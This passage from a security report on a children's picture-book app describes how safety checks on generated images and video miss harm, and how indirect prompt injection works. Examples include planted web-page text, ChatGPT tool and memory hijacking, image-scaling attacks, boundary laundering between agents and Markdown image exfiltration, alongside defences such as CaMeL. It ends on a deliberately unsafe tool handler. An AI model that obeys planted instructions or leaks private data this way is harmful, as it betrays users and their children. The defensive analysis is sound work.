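1. CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared numerical space, turns the picture and the prompt into vectors of 768 numbers each.
2. A cross-attention layer adjusts each vector in light of the other, so the detector can represent "reaches for it" differently beside a toy and beside a knife.
3. A small network gives the image and the text separate weights, ω_img and ω_txt, according to how much each seems to matter. The detector combines the weighted vectors into one: h = W[ω_img·h_img ; ω_txt·h_txt], where W is a matrix learned in training.
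4. The detector scores the combined vector against each unsafe concept. If the highest score passes a threshold, it flags the request.

The detector learned to give an unsafe pair a high score for its own concept and a low score for other concepts, and to give the safe version of the pair a low score. The table compares its accuracy on prompts that stated the harm openly with that of some alternatives Ma and colleagues tested.

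| Detector | Both unsafe | Only text unsafe | Only image unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, text only | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.500 |
| CLIP score, image only | 0.779 | 0.500 | 0.779 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.955 | 0.959 | 0.637 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.837 |
| LatentGuard with an image score | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.773 |
| ConceptGuard | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.944 |

Detectors that received only the text or only the image did no better than chance when the harm was in the other input. LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, two general models that accept both, still did much worse when only the image was unsafe. ConceptGuard had the best result in that case, and its overall accuracy was 0.976 on a test that included prompts with synonyms and adversarial wording. Averaging the image and text vectors gave 0.944 overall, so ConceptGuard's more complex method improved accuracy by only 0.032.

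Ma and colleagues then built a second test set of 2,085 pairs from 695 prompts in an existing video-safety benchmark. ConceptGuard scored 0.960 without further training, compared with 0.882 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The set tests performance on new prompts reasonably well but on new sources less well, because Grok-3 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 again supplied much of the material.

When ConceptGuard flags a request, it can also suppress the detected concepts in the numerical form of the text during the early steps of generation and edit the opening picture. On 100 unsafe prompts, this reduced the share of harmful videos from 90% to 10%, as judged by Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Editing the picture alone left 62% harmful, because a video could start from a safe frame and then follow the harmful text. An earlier method that worked only on the text left 80% harmful.

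The paper presents ConceptGuard as a way to address harm that emerges "even when individual modalities appear benign", but every unsafe pair in its tests contains at least one unsafe input, so none resembles the mushroom page. The detector may catch such pages because it combines the two inputs, but its accuracy of 0.976 is not evidence that it can. Its list of concepts includes bombing, bribery and poaching, but not poisonous food.

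### Harm in the order of the pictures

A series of pictures can imply an event that no single picture shows. Suppose a cub named Fern plays with her brother on a frozen pond on page 8, page 9 shows a hole in the ice, and Fern walks home alone on page 10. This sequence implies that her brother drowned. In reverse order, the same pictures show Fern going for a walk, noticing the hole and then playing with her brother, which doesn't suggest a drowning.

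Video services face this problem constantly. A common check samples some frames from a clip, scores each one and blocks the clip if any score is too high. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *The Temporal Moderation Gap*, proved that a check of this kind can't detect harm that depends only on order. If s(f) is the harm score of a frame, then even a check that examines every frame computes

score of the clip = max { s(f₁), s(f₂), …, s(f_T) }

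Shuffling the frames doesn't change the largest score, so the check must classify a harmful clip and its harmless shuffle the same way, and it will be wrong about one of them.

To test whether such clips occur in practice, the researchers rebuilt a typical safety system from public tools, with a check that sampled 8 of 97 frames. They took 52 descriptions of harmful sequences of actions from a benchmark and generated four clips from each. For 32.7% of the descriptions, at least one clip passed the check even though an automatic judge that viewed the frames in order rated it harmful. Among individual clips, the rate was 12.5%. The descriptions were mildly worded but aimed at harm, so the figures measure the weakness of the check, not the chance that a parent's request will go wrong. The figures also depend on the check's threshold, which the researchers set using only 30 harmless clips.

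Across all the wordings tried, 107 harmful clips passed the check. In 35 of them, the check had failed to sample an unsafe frame, which examining every frame would fix. In the other 72, every frame passed.

The researchers also asked 110 people to rate 61 of the clips that had passed, along with 64 harmless ones for comparison. Each person saw the material in only one form, and the researchers counted a harm rating above 50 out of 100 as a vote to block.

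| Form shown | Clips that had passed the check | Harmless clips |
|---|---|---|
| Video in the correct order | 70.6% | 5.0% |
| Eight stills | 59.8% | 4.6% |
| Shuffled video | 16.0% | 4.6% |
| Reversed video | 12.9% | 5.0% |
| Single frame | 9.8% | 4.6% |

The eight stills most resemble a picture book. People voted to block them almost as often as the video, so a series of pictures can convey this kind of harm without motion. A reviewer who sees one page at a time has the same limited view as the people who saw a single frame.

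A better image classifier wouldn't be enough. The researchers took 29 clips in which every frame had passed and showed the frames one at a time to a strong vision-language model, which flagged only 24.1% of the clips. A detector that viewed the frames as a sequence could tell a harmful clip from the same clip with its frames shuffled 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is probably inflated, because the same model had selected the harmful clips.

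Cao, Ding and colleagues found a similar advantage when they tested defences for video that viewers watch while it is being made. Without a defence, viewers saw an average of 46.25 harmful frames out of 81. Sending suspicious segments to a model that judged them as video reduced the average to 2.35, compared with 8.26 when such segments were judged frame by frame. Harmful sequences of actions were still the hardest category. The two studies share a lead author, so they are not fully independent.

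A live video service has to judge each segment before the later ones exist. The picture-book app can wait until it has all twelve pages, then check the words and pictures together in reading order before the parent opens the book.

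## How can hidden instructions reach later stages, and can the agent's design stop them?

A stranger can also change the picture book on purpose, through indirect prompt injection. They only need access to a page that the app's agent will read, not to the app itself.

### Why there is no firm line between instructions and data

Databases, like language models, can treat data as instructions. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a web form, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's text so that the database never runs the text as a command.

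In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explains why language models have no equivalent. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and a warning that the fox page is only data is more text to predict from.

David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program with privileges that someone without them can trick into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix prompt injection.

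*Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that none had a dedicated mechanism for separating instructions from data. Putting instructions in the system prompt and data in the user's message was not enough to keep them apart. Better prompts and extra training also failed to produce a model that separated the two reliably and remained useful.

*ASIDE* (2025) tries to build the distinction between instructions and data into the model. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is normally the same whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. ASIDE rotates the embeddings of data, so the same token has a different embedding in data than in an instruction. This improved separation scores even without safety training, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions hidden in data. Also,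 a developer who rents a language model over an API usually can't change its embeddings.

More recent models resist most attacks but not all. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3%. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

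These rates come from determined attackers, so they don't predict what an ordinary fox page will do. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be about 63% (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

### One sentence on its way to the image tool

Suppose the owner of the fox page also runs a toy shop. The owner adds a sentence to the page in small print, telling AI systems to feature the shop in anything they make about foxes. The table shows what that sentence, or a more harmful one, could change at each stage of the chain.

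| Handover | How the sentence may travel | What it could change |
|---|---|---|
| Web page to research notes | The agent acts on it at once or copies it into the notes | The choice of tool, and any private data the agent can read |
| Notes to story | As a supposed fact about where foxes live | The plot and wording |
| Story to storyboard | As a shop in one scene or a logo on Fern's scarf | One picture, or all twelve |
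| Storyboard to image prompts | As scene text, read by a model that writes tool calls | The picture, the choice of tool again, and private data placed in a prompt |
| Image prompt to generation service | As part of the prompt | The picture, and what an outside company learns about the family |

The first handover is the most dangerous if one model both reads the web and controls the tools. That model could run another search, overwrite a saved story or order a hundred pictures at the app's expense. It may also have access to the parent's account. If the app stores the child's name and home town to personalise books, a planted instruction could get both into an image prompt. The prompt then goes to an outside service, and the details may appear in a picture that the family shares. (Links in a generated page can leak data too.)

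The model that writes the story may have no tools, so it can only produce text. But that text may not show where an idea came from. The sentence on the web page is plainly addressed to AI systems, so a filter might detect it. In the story, it may become "Fern trotted past the window of the toy shop", which contains no command for a filter to detect because the model has already followed the instruction.

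At the storyboard stage, a logo on Fern's scarf can end up in the description that the app copies into every prompt. In the next stage, the model that writes the tool calls has to read the scenes. If the hidden sentence still reads as an instruction by then, it could affect the tools even if it had no effect at the research stage.

The sentence could also disappear at any handover. A model asked for five facts about foxes may leave out the toy shop, and many planted sentences probably disappear at that step. But the app's developer can't control when this happens.

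### A web page that started ChatGPT's image tool

Part of this chain has worked on a real product. In 2024, *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, described web pages whose text made ChatGPT call DALL·E, its image generator at the time. A user only had to paste the page's address into a new chat.

In a second demonstration, the page made ChatGPT draw a picture based on its stored memories, the facts about a user that it keeps between conversations. According to the blog, personal information might end up in the image. Other pages added or deleted memories, and these attacks worked nearly every time in the blog's tests. An added memory could be a particular problem for a picture-book app, because it could influence every later book even if the agent never opened the page again.

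OpenAI had already introduced protections that stopped some older demonstrations, but small changes in wording got past them. Embrace The Red traced the weakness to the lack of a trust boundary between the page, the user's words and the system prompt with its memories. Its recommendations included tracking untrusted data and not calling powerful tools automatically once such data is present.

The demonstration is two years old and doesn't show how ChatGPT behaves now. The combination of tools is still relevant because the thinking mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0 also pairs web search with image generation. Willison describes in *The Summer of Johann* (2025) a pattern that Rehberger found across his later cases and named the "AI Kill Chain", in which an injection creates a confused deputy, which then calls a tool automatically.

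Asking a person to approve each call can break that chain. But a parent who has to approve twelve image prompts may stop reading after the third, and even if they read every prompt, the toy shop would look like an ordinary part of the story.

### When a model reads the pictures

Images can also carry instructions back to a language model. A model may review each finished page, or the agent may look at a photograph of a fox from the web before describing Fern. In either case, any writing in the image becomes part of the model's input. If a planted sentence leads the generator to paint a signpost with words on it, those words will reach the reviewing model.

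Text in an image can also be invisible to people. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes an attack that exploits how many AI systems shrink large images before the model receives them. The researchers made images that looked harmless at full size but revealed instructions when shrunk. In Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line tool, one image caused the model to send a user's calendar data to an attacker's email address. The calendar add-on approved every tool call without asking the user.

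The technique also worked on Gemini's web interface, Google Assistant and several other products. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture but gave the model the small one, so even a careful user would have checked the wrong image. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking images, and showing users exactly what the model receives after any change. It also says text in an image should never start a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit approval.

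An image can carry instructions without containing any text. NVIDIA's *Securing Agentic AI* describes tests in which models solved picture puzzles and acted on the answers. Pictures of a printer, a waving person and a globe led a model to write a program that prints "Hello, world". Other sequences produced commands to read or delete a file. Filters that search images for text miss these puzzles. Some newer models process images and words together, so a picture can affect their reasoning without first being converted to text. NVIDIA therefore recommends checking a model's actions before they run, as well as its inputs.

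In both sets of tests, the researchers supplied the image files, so they could set every pixel. A fox photograph from a stranger's website would give an attacker the same control. An attacker has much less control over a generated picture, because they can influence what the generator draws but can't set each pixel. Hidden text that depends on exact pixels would probably not survive image generation, but ordinary lettering on a signpost could.

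### Limiting what untrusted text can do

A model may follow instructions in anything it reads, but a developer can limit what those instructions can make it do. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For example, a picture-book app might let the owner of a page about foxes suggest fox facts but wouldn't let the owner open a child's profile, so a model that has read the page shouldn't be able to open the profile either.

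In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into six designs. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, it should be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They apply the designs to ten example applications, such as an email assistant and a résumé screener, but give no benchmark results.

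In one design, the agent commits to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the address, but it can still change the email's contents.

The dual LLM design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses a planner that has access to tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. The quarantined model's answer goes into a named variable, which the planner can use without seeing the contents. For example, the planner might write "send $SUMMARY to the boss", and ordinary software fills in the summary when it carries out the call.

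A stricter version limits the format of the quarantined model's answers. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each document and returns something like a number or a yes or no. For the fox book, one model per web page could fill in a form with questions such as "Does a red fox have a white-tipped tail?" A misleading page could still cause a wrong answer, but a yes-or-no field has no room for a sentence about a toy shop. The app would lose any interesting fact that the form didn't cover.

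CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, extends the dual LLM design. The planner turns the user's request into a Python program that includes every tool call and every choice between steps. The interpreter that runs this program records where each value came from and which other values influenced it. Before each tool call, it checks this record against a security policy. For example, a policy could stop the agent from emailing private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

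These designs address control-flow integrity and data-flow security. Control-flow integrity means that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan, and a fixed plan provides this. Data-flow security concerns the values that pass through those steps, such as the body of an email or the words of an image prompt. Provenance records and policies help with data-flow security, but only if a developer can write a rule that separates acceptable values from unacceptable ones.

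### How well the designs work, and what they cost

Much of the evidence comes from *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark with 97 office and everyday tasks and 70 tools. It plants instructions in material such as emails and files, then measures how often the attacks succeed and how often the agent completes the user's task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks in its original evaluation, with comparable task performance.

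Simpler defences can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), one model completed 60.9% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack without a defence, but only 32.0% with an injection detector. Repeating the user's request after the untrusted text raised completion to 69.9%. The paper also found that some of the benchmark's planted instructions overwrite information the task needs, such as the details of a bill, so even an agent that ignores the attack can't finish. Completion rates under attack therefore understate what some defences can do.

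A fixed plan is harder to write when the agent can't predict what it will find. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner had to prepare for situations it would never see, such as a cookie notice appearing over a page. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and about 5 calls for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

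On 109 tasks that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5 agent had solved, the version protected by CaMeL solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% with five attempts at each. Foerster and colleagues also tested Fides, a related system that calls the planner again before each step but hides the tools' output from it. Fides did about as well with five attempts, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL.

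Planning is much easier for the picture-book app than for a computer-use agent. The app follows the same steps for nearly every book, and its developer can specify in advance what each tool returns.

### Secure agents can form an insecure chain

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough if one agent's output becomes another's instructions. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues demonstrated this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) with three agents, each running CaMeL. The user asked an orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applicants, and the orchestrator passed work to a database agent and a notification agent. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to also send the data to an outside email address.

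The database agent and the orchestrator both kept to their plans. Each treated the database's contents as untrusted and hid them from its planner. But the orchestrator then put the summary into a plain-English message telling the notification agent what to send. The notification agent treated that message as a request from its user, so its planner read all of it, including the planted instruction. The planner wrote a two-step plan that sent the applicants' data to both Julie and the outsider.

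Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted just by moving from one agent to the next. They prove that the weakness is general under fairly mild assumptions. Two agents and one source of untrusted data are enough for it to occur. An agent that has read the data can pass it to a helper in an instruction, or return it to the agent in charge, which may include it in its next instruction.

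Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each request between agents separate places for instructions and data. If the fox book used a separate illustrator agent, the difference would look like this:

```python
# The scene becomes part of the instruction
illustrator(f"Draw this scene: {scene}")

# The instruction and the scene travel separately
illustrator(
    message="Draw the scene stored in the variable 'scene'.",
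    variables={"scene": scene},
)
```

In the second version, the illustrator's planner reads only the fixed message. The interpreter rejects any message that depends on a tool's output, so a planner can't mix tool output into the message by mistake. The interpreter also keeps the record of the scene's origin when the scene moves to the new agent.

To test the protocol, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of agents and ran 949 attacked tasks for each model and setup. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

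| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL in each agent provided most of the protection. The attacks that still succeeded all used boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped every one. Zero successful attacks in 949 tasks is still consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. GPT-5.5 had no failures even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn against treating it as immune, because attackers who adapt to a model may succeed more often than a fixed set of attacks.

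The number of completed tasks fell much more than "comparable performance" would suggest. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

Most failures happened because the planner committed to a program before seeing any data, and the data then called for a step that the program did not include. Sometimes an agent could not find the requested information and returned something similar, which the program then used. A fox book could go wrong in the same way if a search for red foxes returned a page about Arctic foxes.

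### The fox book as a fixed program

The app's steps barely change between books, so its developer can write the program by hand instead of having a model plan it. In the simplified version below, a quarantined model does all the reading and writing.

```python
page   = fetch_page(search("facts about red foxes"))
notes  = quarantined("List five facts about foxes", page)
story  = quarantined("Write a 12-page bedtime story", request, notes)
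scenes = quarantined("Describe one picture per page", story)

for n in range(1, 13):
    picture = generate_image(page=n, size="1024x1024",
                             prompt=scenes[n])
    if not review(picture):
        picture = PLAIN_BACKGROUND
    add_to_book(n, story[n], picture)

add_dedication(child_name)
```

The sentence about the toy shop can influence the notes, the story and the scenes. It can't trigger a new search, change the size of a picture or add a thirteenth picture, because the developer's code controls those. It also can't get the child's name into a prompt, because the quarantined model never receives `child_name`. Ordinary code prints the name on the dedication page at the end.

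This protection fails if the parent types the child's name into the request, since the request goes to the model that writes the story. A separate box for the name would help, as would a check that removes the name from the request before the model reads it.

Provenance tracking adds a second safeguard in case a later version of the program is less careful. Each value has a set of sources, S, and a new value inherits the sources of everything that went into it:

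S(output) = S(input 1) ∪ S(input 2) ∪ … ∪ S(input n)

The scene for page 5 therefore has the sources {parent's request, fox page}. If a developer later adds the child's name to the prompt, the sources become {parent's request, fox page, private profile}. A rule against sending the image service any value with "private profile" among its sources would block the call.

The records can have gaps because, as Peters-Gill and colleagues report, CaMeL's interpreter can miss influence that comes through a choice between steps. Suppose the program sets Fern's fur to white if the fox page mentions snow and leaves it red otherwise. Both colours come from the developer's code, so the interpreter may record the result as trusted even though the page determined it. Multi-CaMeL extends the same interpreter, so it has the same weakness. It also covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy, so its guarantee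 would not apply to a character file that several agents read and edit.

The review step has another weakness. The program can only keep the picture or replace it with a plain background, but an image that fools the reviewer can determine which it does. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". In their tests, fake cookie notices inside adverts led a protected agent to click through to an attacker's site. An advert with altered pixels misled the vision model, whose answers still looked plausible, and a second, independent model failed to catch the manipulation.

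The consequences are milder in the fox book, because neither outcome lets the attacker send data anywhere or call another tool. But a false approval would let an unsuitable picture through to the child, which the review is meant to prevent.

### The generator still has to read the story

The fixed program limits which tools run and which private data they receive, but it doesn't determine whether page 5 shows a curious fox, a toy shop or a fox in a trap. All three are scene descriptions that go into the same prompt field and have the same sources. A rule that blocked text influenced by the web page would block the toy shop, but also every other scene in the book.

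Email assistants have the same problem. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a planted instruction can still alter the body of a message even when the plan fixes its recipient. Fixing the recipient prevents some of the worst outcomes, but these designs still leave the content open to tampering, which matters more for a picture book because the content is the product.

A developer could block this route by having the app use stored facts instead of live web pages. A person could check a list of facts about foxes once, and the app could reuse it for every fox book. That would work for foxes and a few dozen other popular animals, but not for a parent who wants a story about whatever their child saw at the aquarium. It also wouldn't stop the model from inventing unsuitable scenes.

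The separation between instructions and data may also be lost when the app sends text to an outside service. Multi-CaMeL works because both agents follow its protocol, but an image service typically accepts one prompt as ordinary text. If the service passes that prompt to a language model for rewriting, the model treats the scene description as a request from its user. The defenses of the three protected agents failed at the same kind of handover, although none of these experiments included an image service.

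The risk depends on what the service's model can do. A model that only rewrites prompts can change the picture, but one that can also search the web might follow a hidden instruction to run a search, outside the app's control. If a service lets developers send prompts directly to the image model, the app can avoid giving the scene to another model with tools.

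## What can generated text do to the software around the generator?

The scene for page 5 also passes through ordinary programs. One sends the request to the image service, another saves the picture, and others make a thumbnail and build the web page. These programs act on particular text characters regardless of what the sentence means, so one that is harmless in a story can be part of a command in a file path or a web page.

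The fixed program for the fox book avoided much of this because the developer's code set the page number and size. Many image tools let the language model fill in every field instead, as in this longer tool call for page 5.

```json
{
  "tool": "generate_image",
  "arguments": {
    "prompt": "A small red fox cub with a white-tipped tail ...",
    "size": "1024x1024",
    "n": 1,
    "filename": "page-05.png",
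    "reference_url": "(address of an earlier picture of Fern)",
    "style": "soft watercolour",
    "caption": "Fern crept out of the den."
  }
}
```

### What each field can do

Image size affects the bill. OpenAI's current image models accept custom sizes within limits, including a maximum of 3,840 pixels per side and 8,294,400 pixels in total. The service would therefore accept 3840x2160, which has nearly eight times as many pixels as 1024x1024. That is far too large for a bedtime book, so the app needs its own shorter list of allowed sizes.

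The number of images requested, "n", multiplies the cost. In an example from OpenAI's price calculator, an image uses 824 output tokens and costs about 2.5 cents, so a book with twelve pictures costs about 30 cents. If the model sets "n" to 10 instead of 1 on every page, the book costs almost $3. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that since July 22, 2026, customers can set a hard monthly spending limit, after which the API returns an error. This caps the developer's bill, but without a limit per book, one runaway book could use up the month's budget and leave every other family without pictures.

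A file name written by the model can include a path to another folder. If the app simply adds that name to the path of its pictures folder, the result may point outside the folder, and the new picture could overwrite one of the app's own files. Security engineers call this path traversal. *CVE-2026-19365* (2026), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes this flaw in the output path of the image-enlarging tool in image-gen-mcp, a server that offers tools to a language model through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). According to INCIBE, an attacker needs local access, but that requirement may offer little protection when the tool takes its arguments from a model that has read a stranger's web page.

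Even without an attacker, two families' books could each have a "page-05.png", and the second would replace the first. The simplest solution is to remove the file name field. OpenAI's current models return the picture as encoded data by default, according to OpenAI's *Images*, so the app can choose the name.

A file name becomes more dangerous if the app pastes it into a command for the shell, the program that runs typed commands. Suppose the app names a file after the book's title, "Fern & the Owl", and then uses a shell command to make a thumbnail of it. In many shells, "&" marks the end of a command, so the shell would try to make a thumbnail of a file called "Fern" and run a program called "the". If a hostile title had the name of a real program after the "&", the shell could run that program.

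Image addresses have caused the same problem. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7653* (2026) covers a tool server for the Rijksmuseum's art collection, whose function for opening a picture in the browser could run other commands. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-7653*, the server added the address to a command line without escaping special characters or checking it against a list of permitted values. Imperva's *Another Critical RCE Discovered in a Popular MCP Server* describes a similar flaw in a Figma tool server that built a command line to contact the design program's API. Programs can avoid the shell by passing the command and each value as separate items in a list, as OpenAI's sample code does when preparing an image with the video tool FFmpeg.

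The reference address tells the app where to find an earlier picture of Fern. If the app downloads from any address the model writes, it may fetch something from its own internal network, such as an administration page that outsiders can't reach. This is called server-side request forgery. Checking the name in the address isn't enough, because a harmless-looking name can point to an internal machine or to an outside server that redirects to one.

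The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) entry *CVE-2026-10661* reports an injection flaw in the reference-image address of blender-mcp, a tool server for the 3D program Blender. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-10661* reports that the server used the unchecked value both to open local files and to fetch web addresses, so one field could expose the computer's files and its network. The NVD entry does not confirm this more specific cause.

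If the image service downloads the picture, the request stays off the app's network, but any private data in the address still reaches whoever runs the site. OpenAI's image-editing API also accepts the ID of an uploaded file, so the app can upload Fern's portrait once and look up its ID whenever the model chooses the character "Fern".

Even style options can create a security flaw if the software doesn't check them. In 2024, the developers of url-to-png, a service that turns web pages into pictures, fixed a flaw in how it named saved files. The code built each name from the page's address and the chosen options, but cleaned only the address. According to the advisory on Ecosyste.ms, this could have let someone write files outside the intended location. The fix cleaned the options too.

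A style option can also be a file path. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *document-illustrator* (2026), an automated audit of an agent add-on, flagged an option that reads a local style file and sends its contents to an image service. The audit rated the add-on safe overall, and automated audits can misread code, so the finding justifies inspecting the option but doesn't prove a flaw.

### Prompts that a program reads as commands

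The prompt has to allow free text, but several programs may read part of that text as an instruction. The first is the app itself. If it builds the JSON request by pasting the prompt between quotation marks, a quotation mark inside the prompt, as in "Boo!" said Fern, will end the field early. The request may fail, or the text that follows may become a new field. A standard JSON library prevents this by escaping quotation marks inside the prompt, so that they are treated as ordinary characters.

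Templates carry a similar risk. Suppose the app stores its page layout with the placeholder `{child_name}` and fills in all placeholders just before the book is ready. If it runs the same step on image prompts, it would send the child's name to the image service whenever a generated scene contains that placeholder. Keeping the name out of the model's input would not prevent this, because the model can write the placeholder without knowing the name. The app should fill in placeholders only in templates its developers wrote, never in generated text.

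Some generators have their own prompt syntax. Midjourney treats certain words after two hyphens as settings, such as the shape of the picture or things to leave out. In ComfyUI, a popular program for building image pipelines, round brackets give the words inside them more weight, and the interface picks one option at random from a list in curly brackets. A storyboard that describes the den as "(very, very dark)" could produce a darker picture than the author wanted, and a writer who types two hyphens as a dash could change a setting by accident.

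How an app should handle command syntax in generated text depends on the generator. The app could replace double hyphens with commas for Midjourney and mark brackets as literal text for ComfyUI. If the developer later changes generators, the old rules may leave the new generator's commands active.

OpenAI's API has separate fields for settings such as size and quality, but if a developer leaves size, quality or background on "auto", the model chooses a value based on the prompt. OpenAI recommends explicit values for estimating costs. Explicit values also prevent a description of a vast, detailed forest from leading to a more expensive picture. OpenAI says its GPT image models accept prompts of up to 32,000 characters. The full prompt for page 5 has 150, so a limit of 1,000 would leave plenty of room for a scene but much less for other text.

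### When the text becomes a web page

The app has to encode the story and captions before a browser displays them, and the correct encoding depends on where the text goes. An angle bracket is the main danger between two formatting tags, but a quotation mark can be enough to cause a problem inside a tag. If the app uses the caption `"Boo!" said Fern` as the description of a picture, the first quotation mark may end the description, and the browser will treat the next words as further settings for the picture. OWASP therefore recommends encoding output for the context in which it will be used, such as a web page or a database query.

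Language models often write in Markdown, a notation for headings, links and pictures. If the app converts the story from Markdown to a web page, an image link in the text becomes a picture that the browser loads automatically. The picture's address can contain data, which the server that receives the request can record.

In an OWASP example, a tool summarizes a web page that contains a hidden instruction, and the model follows it by collecting sensitive content from the user's conversation and sending it to an attacker's server. In the fox book, the story model has read the parent's request, which may mention the child's name or a recent illness. An instruction planted on the fox page could lead the model to put those details in an image link. Opening the book would then send them to the attacker, because browsers load images without a click.

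Many apps make a printable PDF by loading the web page on their own server. The same image link could then make the server fetch an internal address, even though the image tool no longer accepts addresses.

A picture book doesn't need links or Markdown in its story, so the app can treat the story as plain text and add pictures only from its own storage. OWASP also recommends a strict Content Security Policy, a set of rules a website sends to the browser about which scripts, pictures and other material it may load. A policy that allows pictures only from the app's own server would block the leaking link if the encoding failed. The program that makes the PDF needs its own restrictions on network access because it may not enforce the same policy.

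### Pictures that can contain scripts

Most picture formats store coloured dots, but SVG stores shapes as text, in a notation similar to a web page's. An SVG file can therefore contain scripts, which a browser may run if someone opens the file directly or the app inserts its contents into a page.

ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced SVG export on November 4, 2026. OpenAI's developer guide confirms that its API can now return SVG files. The API makes a reference picture and a second model then writes the SVG, so the customer pays for both. According to the guide, the file is static and does not support scripts, external resources or embedded photographs.

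If that holds, an SVG from OpenAI shouldn't run anything. But the assurance doesn't cover SVG files from another generator, a web search or a language model that writes the shapes itself. A watercolour fox doesn't need SVG, so the picture-book app can request PNG and reject everything else. An app that needs SVG can convert the file to PNG or display it with a web page's image tag, where browsers don't run its scripts.

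The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's advisory *ComfyUI stored XSS and path traversal vulnerabilities* (2026) describes four flaws, two of which involve SVG files. In one, ComfyUI's list of dangerous file types that the browser shouldn't open directly omitted SVG. In the other, a separate part of the program that served users' files had never received that protection. A script in an SVG file could read settings, saved pipelines, and access tokens stored in the victim's browser.

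A list of forbidden types lets through anything its author forgot. A list of permitted types would have blocked SVG until someone added it.

In the other two flaws, ComfyUI added a file name to a folder's path without checking that the result stayed inside that folder, so someone without an account could find out which files existed on the computer and read any that were images. CISA describes people, not language models, sending the files and requests, but an agent that writes ComfyUI pipelines would supply some of the same values, so it could trigger these two flaws too.

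The table gives the severity of each flaw on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Versions 3 and 4 can produce very different scores for the same flaw.

| Software | Source of the problem | CVSS 3 | CVSS 4 | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComfyUI | SVG files | 8.2, high | Not given | Version 0.28.0 |
| ComfyUI | File names | 7.5, high | Not given | Version 0.28.0 |
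| image-gen-mcp | Output path | 5.3, medium | 1.9, low | None named |
| Rijksmuseum server | Image address | 6.3, medium | 2.1, low | None named |
| blender-mcp | Reference-image address | Not given | 2.1, low | Patch available |

The version 4 score for blender-mcp comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-10661* (2026). INCIBE also notes that the developers of image-gen-mcp and the Rijksmuseum server had not responded to reports of the flaws. The scores don't account for where someone has installed the software, so a flaw scored 2.1 could matter a great deal on a server that stores children's profiles.

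### A tool handler, before and after

A tool handler is the code that carries out a tool call. The simplified handler below uses the model's text unchanged. `service.create` and `make-thumbnail` stand in for a real image service and a real program.

```python
def generate_image(args):
    reference = requests.get(args["reference_url"]).content
    picture = service.create(
        prompt=args["prompt"] + ", " + args["style"],
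        size=args["size"], n=args["n"], reference=reference)

    path = "pictures/" + args["filename"]
    open(path, "wb").write(picture)
    os.system("make-thumbnail " + path)
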